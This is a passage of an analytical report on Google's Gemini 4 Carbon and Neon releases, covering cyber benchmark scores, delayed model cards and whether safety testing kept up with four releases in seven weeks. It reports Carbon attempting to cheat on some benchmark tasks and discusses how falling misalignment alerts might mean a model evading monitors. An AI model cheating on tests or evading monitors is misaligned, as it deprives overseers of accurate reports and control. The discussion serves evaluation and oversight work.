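This kind of access is risky because a careless participant could let a criminal take over an account that has no cyber filters, or a dishonest employee could misuse one. Adding organisations helps protect more systems, but it also gives criminals more passwords to steal.

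### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Carbon on 28 October, two weeks after Argon's public release. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it Google's strongest model. Only a small group of cyber defenders received Carbon at first, according to Constantin (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*.

Google ran Carbon without guardrails and reported scores of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding real vulnerabilities, and 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit them. Carbon scored 71.0% on CWE-bench, which tests patching. In Google's internal tests, it was more than twice as successful as Argon at writing secure code. These scores were good publicity for a product aimed at defenders, but SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym also measure skills that an attacker needs.

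Google also reported better behaviour. Carbon triggered almost 80% fewer high-severity misalignment alerts than Argon in Google's internal coding environments. Such an alert means that the model may have acted in a way its developers did not intend. Carbon tried to cheat on 0.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, but never succeeded.

A large fall in alerts is good news if the monitors catch most bad behaviour. But alerts would also fall if a model became better at avoiding the monitors, and Argon had already passed nearly all of Google's tests of stealth and situational awareness. Google could tell the two apart by planting known examples of bad behaviour in the records and counting how many the monitors catch. It could also have people read a random sample of sessions that raised no alert.

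Carbon's safety documents were slower to appear than Argon's. Argon's model card is dated the day of its public release. In early November, Google DeepMind's list of model cards had none for Carbon, although it included a card for a different model dated 5 November, eight days after the Carbon announcement. Google may have been waiting to publish the card until Carbon was more widely available, or it may have used the framework's exemption for small, low-risk releases.

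That exemption suits a model given to a few vetted organisations, but it doesn't cover a wide release. Google had set an introductory price for Carbon that ran until 30 November, according to *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for programmers. This suggests that Google was selling Carbon by mid-November.

### Gemini 4 Neon

Google released Neon on 18 November and skipped the stage in which only defenders have access. Paying developers and subscribers to the Gemini app could use it straight away. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a cheaper model for complex coding and analysis.

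Neon is cheaper than Carbon but about as capable overall. On an index that combines several tests, Neon scored 61 at its highest effort setting and Carbon scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon was weaker at exploiting software flaws, scoring 48.3% on ExploitGym against Carbon's 54.8%. Defenders already had access to a model that was better at this, which may be why Google saw no need to give them another head start.

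The November list of model cards has no card for Neon either, but the list may predate Neon's release.

### Whether Argon's results can stand in for new tests

It is unclear whether Google fully assessed Carbon or Neon, or relied on its assessment of Argon. Under the framework's rule for later versions, Google could rely on Argon's assessment only if Carbon and Neon shared Argon's foundational training run and had gained no abilities that could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

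Argon's results are a better substitute for testing Carbon and Neon in some areas than in others. Google already could not rule out that Argon had reached the biological and cyber CCLs, so it can treat Carbon and Neon the same way without testing whether they are more dangerous. It would still need to test the safeguards on each new model, because a jailbreak that fails on Argon might work on Neon.

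The reassuring results are harder to apply to a later model. Google ruled out the chemical, radiological and nuclear TCLs for Argon "with reasonable confidence", but a stronger model could have crossed one of them, and nobody would know without another test. The same is true of AI research, particularly since Google said its teams had seen Carbon work for days at a time on long engineering tasks.

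Google could not reuse Argon's 12 scenarios to measure how much Carbon had improved at cyberattacks, because no model can score more than 12. Outside benchmarks still leave some room for higher scores. Neon's score on ExploitGym, for example, is evidence that it is less dangerous than Carbon in one respect, but ExploitGym does not test chemistry.

Neon's performance also depends on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis found that Neon matched Carbon at "high" and slightly outperformed it at "xhigh", which lets the model do more work on each task. Google would therefore need to run its dangerous-capability tests at the highest setting customers can buy.

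### What four models in seven weeks ask of the testers

Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. When Carbon came out, Kavukcuoglu said it showed "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward", in a statement that Constantin quoted. Testers have to keep up with that pace or rely more on tests of earlier models.

The EU's code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The table shows the latest date a round of that length could have started and still finished by each announcement.

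| Model | Announced | Latest start for a round of 20 working days | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 2 September | Vetted cyber defenders |
| Carbon | 28 October | 30 September | Vetted cyber defenders |
| Neon | 18 November | 21 October | Paying developers and subscribers |

On this schedule, a full round for Carbon would have begun on the day Google announced Argon, while the company still had to finish its safety report and prepare for Argon's public release. The round for Neon would have begun a week before the Carbon announcement. Four full rounds would take 80 working days, and seven weeks contain only 35, so the testers would have had to run more than two rounds at once on average.

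Google can cope with some of this by using more computers. Automated cyber tests can run hundreds of attempts in parallel, and testers can reuse questions from one model to the next. Adding experts is harder. A specialist who spends three weeks trying to get dangerous biological advice from Carbon can't spend those weeks on Neon, and few people have the right training and are trusted enough to do this work.

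Some tests take a long time no matter how many people Google hires. The randomised laboratory trial with novices lasted eight weeks, and Google released these four models in less time than that. By the time anyone could run such a trial on Argon, customers would be using its successors. A fair test of Carbon's ability to work for days also takes days per attempt, while Google gave Gemini 3 Pro two hours per attempt on its AI research tasks.

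Frequent releases can make testing easier. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a full assessment of one is a good guide to the next, and a short set of checks may be enough. But small gains add up. Suppose Google ignored a four-point rise on some test but repeated the full assessment after a ten-point rise. Three releases could then add 12 points without triggering a new assessment. Google can avoid this by comparing each new model with the last one it fully assessed, rather than with the one released three weeks earlier.
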